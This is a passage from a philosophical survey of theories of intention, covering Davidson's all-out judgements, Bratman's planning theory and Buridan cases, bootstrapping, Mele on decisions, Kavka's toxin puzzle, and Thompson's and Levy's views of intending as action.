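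Davidson does not claim to have reduced intention to any of them. To do that, he would have to explain what makes a judgement all-out without using the idea of intention or will, and he admits he has not done this. The example of the woman and her telephone shows the difficulty. The easiest way to distinguish her all-out judgement from her view of what her reasons support is to say that the all-out judgement is the one she has settled on, but settling on something is what we were trying to explain.

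The theory is therefore less reductive than the one Davidson offered in 1963, which needed only wants, beliefs and actions, suitably connected. He now needs all-out judgements as well, even for the cook who adds sage to a stew. Ferrero notes that Davidson gives more space to arguing against rival reductions than to explaining what intentions are like.

Hossein Khani regards the lack of a reduction as an advantage. He compares Davidson with Crispin Wright, who suggested that a person's judgements about her own intentions, when she is attentive and not deceiving herself, determine what she intends rather than merely report it. On Hossein Khani's reading of Davidson, a person intends to do something because she judges that she intends it, and Davidson has no need to explain intention in other terms. This would help to explain why people usually know what they intend, but it relies on the wrong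 judgement. For Davidson, the man with the squirrels judges that building a house for them is desirable. He might hold that judgement all winter without considering what he intends, and on Davidson's theory he would have had the intention before his neighbour asked.

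## 1985 to 1987: Bratman's objections and the planning theory

Davidson had described an intention as an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable, but he had not said whether the person must judge it better than everything else she could do, or only no worse. Michael Bratman, a former student of Davidson's who had earlier described Sam and his bottle of wine, pressed the question in *Davidson's Theory of Intention*. The paper first appeared in 1985, in a volume of essays to which Davidson contributed replies, and Bratman reprinted it in 1999. He argued that the theory faces two serious difficulties, and that both arise because Davidson took too narrow a view of what intentions do.

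### The two bookstores

A man can stop at one of two bookstores on his way home. He knows he can't visit both, and he finds them equally attractive. Most people in his position just decide on one. Bratman thinks the man can do this while still regarding the other store as just as good.

Suppose that an all-out judgement in favour of an action is a judgement that the action is *at least as good as* any alternative. The man judges this of going to store A and of going to store B. If these all-out judgements are intentions, he intends to go to A and also intends to go to B. Davidson's one limit on intention, that nobody can intend what she thinks impossible, does not prevent this, because the man thinks that he can go to A and that he can go to B.

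Bratman objects that rational intentions should combine, a requirement called agglomeration. If someone rationally intends to do A and, at the same time, to do B, it should be possible and rational for her to intend to do both. Wants need not combine in this way. A philosopher may reasonably want to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, knowing that there isn't time for both, but it would be irrational for him to intend each. The man in our example cannot intend to visit both stores, because he thinks it impossible. So on the "at least as good" reading, he has two intentions that are each reasonable by Davidson's standards but that he cannot combine.

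Davidson might answer that once the man intends to go to A, going to B is no longer consistent with his beliefs, so he cannot intend that too. But this answer works only if the man believes he will go to A, and Davidson had argued at length that a person can intend to do something without believing that she will.

An all-out judgement might instead mean that the action is *better than* any alternative. Davidson's 1970 principles about weakness of will suggest that he meant this, since they concern judging one option better than another. On this reading, the man cannot have both intentions, since A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. But he cannot have either, because he thinks neither store is better. He can intend to stop at *a* bookstore if he judges that better than going straight home, but he cannot intend to stop at A until he finds something in its favour. Yet people choose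 between equally good options all the time without finding a reason to prefer one.

### Davidson's coin

Philosophers call choices like this one Buridan cases, after a donkey that starves between two identical bundles of hay. The donkey does not appear in the writings of John Buridan, the fourteenth-century philosopher, and Chislenko prefers an earlier example. In about 1095 the philosopher and theologian Al-Ghazali imagined a hungry man who may take only one of two similar dates, and held that he would surely take one. Leibniz argued that the balance in such cases is never perfect, because something in the animal or its surroundings always tips it, perhaps without its noticing. Spinoza accepted that a man in perfect balance would die. Neither response helps Davidson much. An unnoticed difference might cause the man to take the date on the left, but it would not lead him to *judge* that date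 better. Spinoza's answer does not fit shoppers, who do choose between identical soup cans.

Davidson answered Bratman in "Replies to Essays", and Chislenko quotes the central passage. Davidson agreed that people sometimes have to decide without obvious grounds. But if they have a reason to reach some decision, he said, they find grounds outside the options themselves, such as a coin toss. Their need to choose then causes them to prefer the option the toss indicates. He called this "a trivial ground for preference, but a good enough one" when there are no others. So Davidson kept the "better than" reading and denied that the tie lasts until the person forms an intention.

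Chislenko is sympathetic to this reply because he thinks that an intention is a belief about what one ought to do, and so he faces the same problem. But he argues that the coin does not solve it. Before tossing the coin, the man has to match heads with one store and tails with the other, and he has no more reason to match heads with A than with B, so the matching is another Buridan case. Nicholas Rescher suggested adopting a policy, such as always taking the first option mentioned, but a policy of taking the last one would do just as well, so the man must choose between policies. If he can match heads with A, or adopt one policy and not the other, without thinking it better, then he could have chosen store A in the same way, without the coin.

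Chislenko's own solution is that people can decide to let themselves act without intending any particular movement. As a student he used to sit by a river and could never decide how long to stay. His policy became to stay until he noticed that he had already got up and started walking, and then to go home. The man with the dates can do something similar. He thinks he ought to take a date, and he lets himself begin to move. When he notices that he is moving towards the date on the left, it is now closer, so he can judge that he ought to take it and finish the movement intentionally. On this account he never intends to take a particular date while he thinks the other just as good.

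This works well for things within reach, but it is harder to apply to a man who settles at breakfast on going to store A that afternoon, because his body has not started moving towards either store. Perhaps he happens to think of A and sticks with it because going back and forth would waste time. Davidson might count the time saved as a small but sufficient advantage of A. But happening to think of an option and sticking with it seems to be just what Bratman means by deciding between tied options.

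Ruth Chang argues that two options may be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are too different to count as equal. Choices between such options cause more trouble. Suppose a woman must choose between joining an orchestra and training as a nurse, and after long thought she finds neither better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary from the orchestra would make it the better choice. But she may hear about the extra money and be no nearer to a decision. Setiya uses this kind of case against Chislenko, because small advantages that emerge once a person starts to drift towards an option will not make it better than the other.

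The same example counts against Davidson's use of the coin. If fifty pounds a year doesn't make the orchestra better, it is hard to see how a coin landing heads could. The woman might still toss one and abide by the result, but that would settle her decision without giving her a reason to think the orchestra better. Davidson could reply that she "prefers" the orchestra to nursing only in the sense that she goes along with the coin. But then preferring an option is just choosing it, and we learn nothing about intention by calling it a judgement of this kind.

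### What an intention does before the time to act

Bratman thought Davidson had tried to explain intentions for the future with materials he had designed for explaining actions. Davidson asks which reasons lead to an intention, and how the intention leads to an action when the time comes. He says little about the period in between. Ferrero calls this the "downstream" side of intention and agrees that Davidson neglected it.

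This period matters in the bookstore example. Once the man has settled on A, he can look up the bus and arrange to meet a friend at the café next door. While he judges only that the two stores are equally good, he has no basis for doing either, and his friend has no basis for expecting him at the café. Bratman pointed out that someone who wants to coordinate with him needs to know what he *intends*, and cannot work this out from his beliefs and desires, because these leave the two stores tied. The tie therefore shows that an intention can settle a matter that a person's values leave open.

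Setiya thinks this diagnosis is not entirely fair to Davidson. An all-out judgement can also serve as a starting point for further reasoning, as when someone thinks she ought to visit her uncle, must take the train to do so, and therefore ought to take the train. She may also remember the judgement from one day to the next. This is a reasonable defence of Davidson when one option seems best to her, but it doesn't help him when options are tied.

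### The planning theory

Bratman (1987) set out his alternative in the book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. Intentions, on his view, are elements of plans, and we can see what they are by looking at the part they play in a person's reasoning about what to do. Suppose that the man settles at breakfast on going to store A. His intention then differs from a want in several ways:

- It settles the question. He stops weighing A against B, although he could still find things to say for B.
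- It resists reconsideration. He will think again if he hears that A has closed for repairs, but he is not disposed to reopen the matter every time he remembers that B has a better poetry section.
- It prompts reasoning about means. He has to work out how to get there and when to leave the office.
- It restricts his other plans. If a colleague proposes a meeting at five o'clock, he has to refuse, move the meeting or give up the bookstore.

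Wanting to visit A need not do any of this. Bratman calls both wants and intentions pro attitudes, but says that wants merely influence what people do, while intentions are "conduct-controlling". That control isn't absolute, since people sometimes abandon plans or fail to carry them out. But if nothing changes, the man will go to A this afternoon without first checking whether he still prefers it.

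People's plans are usually partial. The man intends to go to A but has not planned which shelf to look at first, and he would waste his time if he did. He fills in the details as he needs them and learns more about the circumstances.

Davidson had asked what it is to intend something that one has not yet begun to do, but not why people form such intentions when they could wait and decide at the time. Bratman gives three reasons. Sometimes people have no time to think at the moment of action, or know that they will think badly then, perhaps because of temptation. Some projects take months, and a person can complete them only if she can rely on what she will do later. People also need to rely on one another. In his 1984 paper *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman called the ability to plan ahead "a kind of universal means", because it helps people to achieve whatever they want.

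These benefits explain the demands that Bratman thinks rational planners meet. Plans are of little use for coordination if they cannot all succeed given what the planner believes, so a person's intentions should be consistent with each other and with her beliefs. She should also intend the means she thinks necessary to her ends, or drop those ends, and she should not keep reopening questions she has settled. Bratman can therefore explain why intentions should combine when wants need not. There would be no reason to hold intentions to these standards if people had no reason to settle things in advance, so his account of what intentions are includes the reason for forming them early. Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable, but a person can make such a report without relying on it for anything.

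The planning theory also offers a test, which Davidson lacked, for telling an intention from a wish. The man who has been meaning all winter to build a squirrel house never decided to build one, but this doesn't matter, because Bratman's account concerns what an intention does once someone has it. If he refuses to let his neighbour fell the oak because he needs it for the squirrels, and notices offcuts of timber that might do for the roof, he is treating the matter as settled. If he would happily let the neighbour fell it and has never thought about timber, it is more plausible that he merely likes the idea.

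### Are plans any help with ties?

In *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass*, Ulatowski (2021) partly defends Davidson, arguing that he never limited what a person may take into account in forming an intention. Her all-out judgement should reflect all her relevant beliefs and desires, and some of those desires may be plans. But if plans are among the things she weighs, Davidson has to explain what a plan is, and a plan seems to consist of intentions. Weighing a plan against other considerations also differs from treating it as settled. The man in the example takes it that he won't be free for the five o'clock meeting, rather than counting "I intend to go to A" as a point against it.

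Ulatowski also denies that Bratman has solved the problem. After settling on A, the man still judges going to B just as desirable, so his plan does not show that A was the right choice. This is true, but Bratman claims only that a person can rationally intend to do something without thinking it better than the alternatives. In requiring a demonstration that the chosen option is the most desirable, Ulatowski assumes the "better than" reading, which Bratman rejects.

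Ulatowski adds the example of Colleen, who wants a Pepsi and knows that the shop usually has two rows of bottles in the refrigerator. On her way there she forms the intention to take one from the left-hand row. When she arrives, there are three rows, and it is not clear that her plan covers the leftmost one. Bratman can say that she may drop the plan and make another, but Ulatowski replies that a plan she can abandon on the spot was useless. That seems too strong. Someone who intends to catch the 8:15 train can abandon the plan if the train doesn't run, but the plan was still useful when she set her alarm. The example does show that it is pointless to settle some things early. Nobody needs to coordinate anything with Colleen's choice of row, so she would do better to intend to buy a Pepsi and choose the row when she gets there. Ulatowski himself suggests that a distinction between general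 and specific intentions might help.

### Can a bad decision justify itself?

The planning theory seems to have the unwelcome consequence that deciding to do something foolish can make it sensible. Suppose that a woman has good reasons not to buy a boat but foolishly decides to buy one. If having decided to do something is a reason to do it, she now has one more reason to buy the boat than before. If the reasons were closely balanced, her decision might tip the balance and make buying the boat sensible merely because she had decided to do it. Bratman called this bootstrapping, after the idea of lifting oneself up by one's own bootstraps.

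He answers that intending to do something is not an additional reason to do it. According to Setiya, Bratman thought that treating an intention as a reason would make its role in reasoning both too strong and too weak. It would be too strong because foolish decisions could justify themselves, and too weak because other considerations can outweigh a reason. But if the woman intends to buy the boat and knows that she can do so only by taking out a loan, she has to take out the loan or give up the boat, however unattractive she finds the loan. So her intention determines which questions she still has to answer, such as how to pay, and which options remain open.

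Setiya describes a difficulty for this answer. Bratman recommends the habit of sticking to plans because it benefits people in the long run. If the reasons for having the habit are also reasons for each act it produces, the woman does have a reason to buy the boat because she decided to, and the bootstrapping problem returns. If they are not, people have good reason to cultivate a habit that will sometimes make them act irrationally. In 1987 Bratman in effect accepted this second result, but he tried to make it less strange by distinguishing two perspectives. Given her plan, the woman reasons well when she arranges the loan, but someone who looks at the plan from outside can still say that she ought not to have it.

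Bratman later adopted John Broome's proposal, which avoids the choice between these two positions. According to Broome, it is irrational to combine intending an end and believing that some means is necessary to it with not intending the means. The woman can escape this combination by giving up on the boat as well as by taking out the loan, so her decision never gives her a reason to borrow. Bratman also came to think that coherent planning matters for more than its results, because it is part of governing one's own life. Philosophers still dispute whether these changes are enough.

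Other philosophers accept that intentions can give people reasons. In *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, Brunero reports that Mark Schroeder and Christine Korsgaard think that intending an end gives a person a reason to take the means. T. M. Scanlon and Chang think that an intention can affect a person's reasons in this way only when she has sufficient but not conclusive reason for each of several options. Brunero offers a version of the bootstrapping objection that he thinks refutes both views.

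The more limited view that Scanlon and Chang hold does not rescue Davidson. On their view, deciding on store A gives the man a reason to go there, so he can judge that A is now the better choice. But he must have the intention before it can give him that reason, and in Davidson's theory the intention is the judgement that the reason was supposed to support.

### Two video games at once

Bratman also used the demand for consistency to attack what he called the Simple View, that anyone who does A intentionally intends to do A. The argument first appeared in *Two Faces of Intention*. He imagines playing a video game in which he guides a missile towards a target. He is skilled, but the game is hard and he doubts he will succeed. If he hits the target in the way he was trying to, he hits it intentionally. He then imagines playing two such games at once, one with each hand, and hitting only the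 first target. He still hits it intentionally, since failing at one game doesn't make his success at the other an accident.

In the last version, Bratman knows that the machines are linked. There is a reward for hitting either target, but he cannot hit both, because both machines shut down if he is about to. He decides that the better chance of a reward is worth the risk of a shutdown, and he plays both. He hits target 1, and the argument runs:

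1. He hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he therefore intended to hit target 1.
3. He tried just as hard, and for the same reasons, to hit target 2, so he intended to hit that as well.
4. He knew that he could not hit both, so his intentions were inconsistent with his beliefs, and he was irrational to have them.
5. But there is nothing irrational about giving each game a try, so the Simple View is false.

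Someone could object to the first step that what the player does intentionally is hit *one of the two targets*. That would be right if he had fired a single gun at two targets close together, hoping to hit one or the other. But in Bratman's case each hand follows its own target. The player corrects his aim at target 1 by watching target 1, and he stops when he sees that he has hit it.

One could instead object to the fourth step by arguing that the player has a good reason to be inconsistent, since he is more likely to win if he goes for both targets. Bratman replies that the player needs only to *try* to hit each target, and can intend that without inconsistency. Hugh McCann objected in 1991 that this leaves Bratman with too many states that resemble intentions, because the player who tries to hit target 1 is plainly guided by something that has hitting it as its aim, though Bratman will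 not call this an intention. One could avoid the extra states by keeping the Simple View and treating consistency as a demand that can be overridden, so that the player intends to hit each target and is sensible to do so. McCann's objection has some force, since it is natural to say that the player moves his left hand "with the intention of" hitting target 1, and Bratman has to treat this phrase as ambiguous.

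Bratman held that when people act intentionally they generally intend something, but not always the thing they do intentionally. The actions that someone may perform intentionally in carrying out an intention make up what he called the intention's motivational potential. Suppose a runner intends to run a marathon and knows that it will wear out her shoes, which are a family heirloom. If she thinks about this as she runs, Bratman would say that she wears them out intentionally. But she doesn't intend to wear them out, since she won't look for ways of doing so if they turn out to be tougher than she expected. The man who pumps poisoned water for his pay is a similar case.

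Bratman was less sure about spontaneous actions. If someone unexpectedly throws him a ball and he catches it, he catches it intentionally, but perhaps without intending anything. In 1984 he left open whether he has an intention in such cases. The diner who reaches for the salt in the middle of an argument raises the same question. If she has no intention, the planning theory does not explain what her action has in common with planning a holiday. Setiya regards this as the theory's most general weakness.

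Bratman did not count Davidson among the defenders of the Simple View. Davidson had come close to saying that a person who intentionally starts her car intends that particular act of starting it, whereas the Simple View concerns an intention that she could have even if the car never started. But the linked games still raise a problem for Davidson's theory. On that theory, the player hits target 1 intentionally only if he judges outright that hitting it is desirable, and he has exactly the same reasons for hitting target 2. If the judgement means "better than any alternative", he can't make it about either target. If it means "at least as good", he makes it about both, and so has two intentions that he knows cannot both succeed. Tossing a coin would not help the player, because he is not trying to choose between the targets.

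Davidson's best answer would be that the player judges it best to give each game a try, and that he hits target 1 intentionally because he does so in carrying out that intention. This is close to Bratman's own view. But Davidson would then lose one of his arguments against Grice's belief condition, because that argument depends on the assumption that the man who intentionally makes ten carbon copies also *intends* to make them. If people can do things intentionally without intending them, Grice can say that the man intended only to try. Davidson would have to rely on his other arguments, such as the one about the sailor.

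## Later disputes: is forming an intention an act, and is having one a state?

The planning theory fits people who decide in advance what to do, but the diner who reaches for the salt in the middle of an argument hasn't decided beforehand to do so. John Searle had already covered such cases in *Intentionality* (1983), where he distinguished a *prior intention*, which someone has before she acts, from an *intention in action*, which she has while she is acting. A man who has suddenly hit someone may say, if asked, that he didn't first form an intention to do it. Searle held that the man still acted intentionally, and that his intention was in the action. Setiya explains the distinction by what the person intends. Before she starts, a woman intends *to paint* the fence, and once she is at work she intends *to be painting* it now.

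Davidson wrote that an intention of exactly the same kind is present before an action and during it. Searle disagreed, holding that raising an arm consists of an intention in action and the arm movement it causes. A prior intention, if the person had one, causes the whole action. Other philosophers made similar distinctions in the 1980s, but not all of these were equivalent. Yair Levy (2020) notes in *Disjunctivism about Intending* that Alfred Mele's "proximal" intentions are prior intentions whose time for action has arrived, whereas Searle's intentions in action are a separate state that is part of the action.

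Searle's distinction concerns when people have intentions. It does not settle how they come to have them, or whether the man who lashed out did anything to acquire his.

### Deciding, and finding that one intends

Mele (2018), in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, reserves "forming an intention" for decisions. On his view, a decision is a mental action, over in a moment, in which the person forms an intention. The reasoning beforehand, however long it takes, is not part of the decision, and the intention arises in the decision itself, not after it. He holds that people decide only when they are uncertain what to do. When Mele unlocked his office door one morning, he intended to unlock it, but he had no doubt about what to do and so had nothing to decide. He says he "passively acquired" this intention, meaning only that he came to have it without any action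 of forming it.

Davidson's phrase "coming to have an intention" covers both deciding and passively acquiring an intention, and he was willing to call any such change something the person does. Mele counts only the decision as an action, so he avoids calling a change that the person may not notice an action. On his account, the man with the squirrel house passively acquired his intention over the winter, much as Mele acquired his in an instant at the door. Mele thinks that intentions acquired either way can lead to intentional action.

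Uncertainty can end without a decision, though. A woman may go to bed unsure whether to paint the fence or dig the garden, and wake up intending to paint the fence without having done anything to end her doubt.

Mele and Thomas Nadelhoffer also asked 202 people about Filomena, who presses the gas pedal when a traffic light turns green, not knowing that her faulty engine will blow fumes at the cyclist behind her. About 97 per cent agreed that she pressed the pedal intentionally, and 94 per cent agreed that she intended to press it. Filomena presumably made no decision at the light, so most people seem willing to ascribe an intention where nobody formed one. This supports Davidson's bolder remark about brief actions, that the diner intends to reach for the salt as she reaches for it. But the survey is evidence of how people use the word "intend", and a philosopher could still doubt that the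 word refers to a state in Filomena.

### Control over decisions

Most recent philosophers of action agree with Mele that decisions are intentional actions. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, describes a difficulty for this view. In a 1987 championship game, the basketball player Magic Johnson decided not to take an open shot, and four seconds later he scored with a hook shot from closer in. When he made the hook shot, he had a definite idea of what he was trying to do, so his intention could guide his movements. He had no such idea to guide his decision against the earlier shot. On Mele's account, a decision is intentional partly because the person intends to decide what to do. But that intention leaves open what she will decide, so it cannot steer her towards one option. It would not help if she intended to decide on that option in particular, since she might as well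 simply intend to take it. Shepherd borrows a comparison from Jenann Ismael, likening the problem to a walker trying to follow the path her own footsteps are making.

Some philosophers conclude that deciding is not something people do. Galen Strawson calls the movement from reasons to a choice a "distinctively rational reflex" that some people experience as action. Wayne Wu thinks that people control their deliberation, which then ends automatically in a decision. Hugh McCann, by contrast, holds that a decision is intentional in itself, because whoever decides intends to decide exactly as she does. Shepherd objects that this doesn't explain how she controls *which* decision she makes. He thinks she controls it through skilled deliberation and the way she directs her attention as she reaches a decision.

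A simpler reply uses Davidson's idea that an action is intentional only under some descriptions. The woman choosing between the fence and the garden wants to settle the matter, and does. Her decision is intentional under the description "making up her mind", which is enough to make it an action, whether or not it is also intentional under the description "deciding on the fence". Mele (2021), in *Deciding*, goes further and argues that a person can intentionally decide to do something without having intended to make that decision. He concludes that ordinary decisions refute the Simple View, which Bratman attacked with his video game example.

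Neither answer requires her to notice the moment she decides. Benjamin Libet asked people to flex their right wrists whenever they wished and to report afterwards when they had become aware of the urge or intention to do so. On average, electrical activity in the brain began to build up about 550 milliseconds before the muscles moved, and people reported becoming aware about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain decides roughly a third of a second before the person is aware of deciding. Mele argues that there is no good reason to place the decision at the start of the build-up, and some evidence that it comes much later. He adds that the participants were picking between moments they were indifferent about, unlike someone deciding whether to accept a job. Even if Libet were right that people notice their decisions late, this would not contradict Davidson, who never claimed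 that they notice them at once.

In *Mental actions*, a post about his 2025 book, Peter Carruthers argues that mind-wandering involves unconscious decisions. When someone's thoughts drift to a new topic, he says, an attentional network in her brain has appraised that topic as more relevant to her concerns, and she has then unconsciously decided to redirect her attention. He thinks that each component of an episode of mind-wandering is an action, but that the whole episode is not, since it normally has no overall goal. By Davidson's standard, a switch of attention is an action only if the person knows of it under some description. But even if we adopt Carruthers's broader standard, his examples of momentary shifts of attention give us no reason to think that the man with the squirrel house must have made a decision he never noticed.

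### A million dollars for an intention

If forming an intention is something people do, they should be able to do it for money. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have that intention. The money will be in your account by ten tomorrow morning, hours before the time for drinking, and you are then free to change your mind.

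If you plan to take the money and leave the toxin alone, then at midnight you will not intend to drink it, so you will get nothing. Deciding to really drink it, because a million dollars is worth a day's illness, doesn't help. By the afternoon the money either is in your account or isn't, and drinking cannot change that. You expect to see this tomorrow, so you expect not to drink. You also can't form the intention now and plan to drop it after midnight, because someone who already plans to drop an intention doesn't have it and, Kavka says, at most intends to intend.

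Your son suggests giving yourself a reason to drink the toxin, either by promising someone who would never release you or by hiring a killer to shoot you if you don't drink. The contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. As midnight approaches, you grit your teeth and mutter, "I will drink that toxin."

Kavka draws two conclusions. The first is that intentions are not inner performances or commands to oneself, because if they were, you could watch the clock and perform or command at the right moment. Davidson had rejected the same theories by comparing intentions with promises and public orders, but Kavka's argument is better because it works even if people can give themselves orders silently. He proposes that intentions are dispositions to act that people base on reasons *for acting*, which are features or consequences of the act that they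 value. The second conclusion is that reasons for intending can differ from reasons for acting. For example, you have "a million reasons" to intend to drink but no reason to drink.

Kavka compares this with belief. People cannot believe whatever they want, because evidence constrains their beliefs, and reasons for acting constrain their intentions in a similar way. Ulrike Heuer develops the comparison in *Reasons to Intend* (2018). A person cannot form a belief for the benefit of having it, and the same seems to be true of an intention whose only benefit comes from having it. Philosophers sometimes call such benefits "state-given" reasons, because they come from being in a state of mind rather than from the truth of the belief or the value of the act.

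Kavka found Davidson's "Intending" generally congenial to his view. If intending to drink the toxin is judging outright that drinking it is desirable, you can intend to drink it only if you see something good about drinking it. The million dollars does not depend on your drinking, so it doesn't count in favour of drinking. Muttering won't change your judgement, just as repeating "I enjoyed that film" won't make you think a dull film was good.

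But Davidson's theory allows that someone could win the money. In his account of weakness of will, a consideration can cause a judgement without supporting it. Your longing for the million might cause you to judge, against everything you know, that drinking the toxin would be desirable. You would be irrational, but you would have the intention and the scanner would detect it. On Davidson's theory, though, you cannot reason your way to the intention from the fact that having it would win you the money. This is weaker than the claim that you cannot form the intention, and Kavka himself sometimes says only that you would have extreme difficulty forming it.

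The difficulty also seems to depend on the illness. If the vial contained plain water and you weren't thirsty, drinking would still earn you nothing, but most people could probably intend to drink it for the sake of the prize. Kavka allows for this, since he says that you cannot intend to act without a reason "at least when you have substantial reasons not to act". The case is harder for Davidson, who must find some trivial ground for judging it better to drink the water, just as he did for preferring one of two equally good bookstores.

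Mele, in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (1992), connects the puzzle with Davidson's 1963 proposal that an intentional action is one done for a reason. Suppose someone could form the intention in order to get the million and then carry it out. He would drink the toxin intentionally, though he had no reason to drink it, and the proposal would be false. Davidson could answer that the man wanted to drink it once he intended to, just as someone who acts "for no reason" still wants to do what he does. As with doodling, whether this answers the objection depends on whether a bare want is a reason.

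### Could it be rational to drink?

David Gauthier and Edward McClennen held that it can be rational to drink the toxin. Gauthier compared whole courses of action. If you intend to drink and then do, you end up rich after a day's illness. If you never form the intention, you get neither the illness nor the money. Forming the intention and not drinking would be better still, but a clear-headed person cannot plan to do that. So the best plan you can adopt is to intend to drink and then drink. Gauthier argued that it is rational to carry out such a plan as long as you are doing better under it than you would have without it. Someone who accepts this expects to drink tomorrow, so she can intend to drink.

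In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Ken Levy (2009) calls this approach the rationalist solution and argues that it fails, because a rational intention does not make the intended act rational. He argues that treating the intention as a promise to oneself does not help, because intending does not create an obligation to keep the intention. Davidson had made the same observation about changing one's mind. Mele (1996) also criticizes both Gauthier and McClennen in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*.

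Their critics seem to be right that by the afternoon, with the money in the bank, you would make yourself ill for nothing. Gauthier can reply that people who think this way never get the money, but this shows only that it would pay to be someone who drinks, which is another state-given reason. On Davidson's theory, however, Gauthier's argument could still make someone rich. Anyone it convinces will sincerely judge that drinking the toxin is desirable, and the billionaire will pay for that intention even if the reasoning behind it is bad.

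In *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, Rudy-Hiller (2019) gives a different account of what stops everyone else from forming the intention. He thinks a person who forms an intention by deliberating must be able to see what could lead her to act on it, whether or not that would justify the act. Ordinary people cannot find anything that would explain their drinking the toxin, so they cannot form the intention, but some extraordinary people could. Kavka gives a possible example, a person so proud of keeping promises to himself that he would never release himself from one. He would promise himself to drink, knowing that pride would make him keep his word.

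Semerani (2025) returned to the question in a talk titled *Intentions, action, and reasons*. She discusses, among other explanations, the view that state-given reasons are not real reasons for intentions at all. This seems too strong for the prize. A million dollars is an excellent reason to *want* the intention, and to hire the hypnotist if the contract allowed it. More plausibly, the prize is a reason to bring about the intention by some other action, but nobody can form the intention by deliberating from the prize.

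The ordinary concept of intention may be looser than the philosophers' concept. *Toxic intentions* (2024) presents three experiments based on Kavka's toxin puzzle. The results suggest that most people do not think intending to do something requires a practical reason to do it, and that they consider intentions as voluntary as decisions. This is evidence against the view that Kavka's constraint is part of the meaning of "intend". It does not show that anyone could pass the scanner's test at midnight, since people may be wrong about what they can bring themselves to intend. If deciding is forming an intention, as Mele thinks, we should expect people to regard the two as equally voluntary.

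### Intending as being on the way

Davidson's argument for a state of intending depended on the example of a man who intended to build a squirrel house and did nothing about it. George Wilson denied that anybody ever intends to do something without doing anything about it. He explained acting for a reason by purpose instead of causes, and in 1989 he extended this to intentions for the future. On his view, a person who intends to do something later is already doing something that he means to contribute to it, though he may only be keeping track of opportunities or biding his time.

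This fits a man who looks out for offcuts of timber in March. But even when he is asleep and not keeping track of anything, he still intends to build the house. Setiya gives another difficult example, a plan to blink at three tomorrow afternoon, which requires no preparation. Wilson could say that the planner is biding his time until three, but a man without such a plan may spend the day exactly the same way. To say that only the planner is biding his time, we have to mention his intention, which is what we were trying to explain.

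In *Life and Action* (2008), Michael Thompson denies that intending is a state, since a state is static. He holds that a person who intends to do something is already making progress towards doing it, though the progress may be so slight that it would be odd to say that she is doing it. He appeals to ordinary speech, in which people say "I'm visiting the zoo next Thursday" long before they set out. And Anscombe saw no real difference between saying that a woman is making tea and saying that she has a kettle on for that purpose.

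According to Setiya, one of the main arguments for this view concerns explanation. We can explain why a cook is breaking eggs by saying that he *intends* to make an omelette or that he *is making* one, and we can explain his intention to break the eggs in the same two ways. A man who breaks eggs because he is making an omelette also breaks them because he intends to make one, as we should expect if intending to make an omelette is a form of being on the way to making one. Another argument is that people intend to *do* things. "I intend to go home" has no natural paraphrase of the form "I intend that...", which makes sense if to intend something is to be on the way to doing it.

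Bianchin, in *Intentions and Intentionality*, reads Thompson as holding that verbs such as "intend" and "want" place an action within a larger one that is still unfolding, and do not name a mental state that causes the action. Russell (2018), in *Intention as action under development*, suggests that an intention is to an action as a tadpole is to a frog. A tadpole is the same animal at an earlier stage, not a separate thing that produces the frog, and many tadpoles never become frogs.

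These comparisons show that one can coherently deny that intention is a separate state, but the arguments for denying it are not conclusive. Setiya suggests that intention may be a state whose function is to guide what it represents, so its object must be something that can be under way. This would explain why people intend to do things, without treating intentions as actions. It is harder to tell whether Thompson's view fits the cases.

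Someone who buys flour and eggs intending to bake a cake next week seems to be preparing to bake, whereas someone who turns on the oven has begun. Thompson can call both stages of one process, and the tadpole example makes this easier to accept. But the woman who plans to blink tomorrow isn't even preparing. The tadpole is at least growing, while nothing about her blink is under way except that she intends it. If intending to blink is enough to make the blink "in progress", Thompson has renamed intention without explaining it.

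Setiya thinks that mistakes are a more telling test. A man intends to walk home by the shortest route but has unknowingly taken a wrong turn. He still intends to take the shortest route. If he is no longer on the way to doing so, intending to do something is not the same as being on the way to doing it, and the theory is false. If he is still on the way, he is progressing towards something that has become impossible, and it is hard to say what directs his steps towards it except his intention. Thompson's defender can answer that the man's understanding of what he is doing directs his steps. But that understanding is in his mind and does not match where he is going, so it looks much like the state that Thompson denies.

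Davidson's later theory handles both cases easily. The woman judges that it would be desirable to blink at three, perhaps because of a bet. The man judges that it is desirable to walk home by the shortest route, and he can keep making that judgement because he doesn't *believe* that he has made it impossible. Setiya adds that people intend not to be hit by a car, or to have either a drink or dessert but not both, and it is unclear what action someone with such an intention is already performing. Davidson could treat these intentions as judgements too, but he spoke only of judging actions desirable and would have to extend his account to omissions.

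Thompson says little about intentions for the distant future. Will Small extended the view to them in 2012 by holding that the steps of the future action are present in the person's thought. Someone who intends to take a trip may not yet have chosen between the train and the plane, but she must know how she *can* get there. Yair Levy replies with his own intention to take a sabbatical abroad in three years. He has no idea what forms he must fill in or whom he must ask, and knows only that colleagues have done it. He can even put off finding out how to find out. This is a good objection to Small's requirement, and many plans for distant years seem just as sketchy.

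### Intention without a common state

Levy agrees with Thompson that we should explain intention through action, but he allows that intentions for the future may be states. He denies only that people are in a state of intending *while they act*. He models his view on disjunctivism about perception, which holds that seeing a dagger and hallucinating one are different kinds of experience, even if people can't tell them apart, and that we understand the hallucination by comparison with the seeing.

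Levy's version concerns a person who does one thing with the intention of doing another, such as gathering wood with the intention of making a fire. According to Levy, one of two things must then be true:

- She is gathering wood intentionally, and she is doing so because she is intentionally making a fire.
- She is performing some kind of botched fire-making, for example because the wood is too damp to burn.

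He denies that the successful fire-maker and the unsuccessful one share a state of intending. He argues that we understand botched actions through successful ones, just as we understand a broken clock by knowing what a working clock does.

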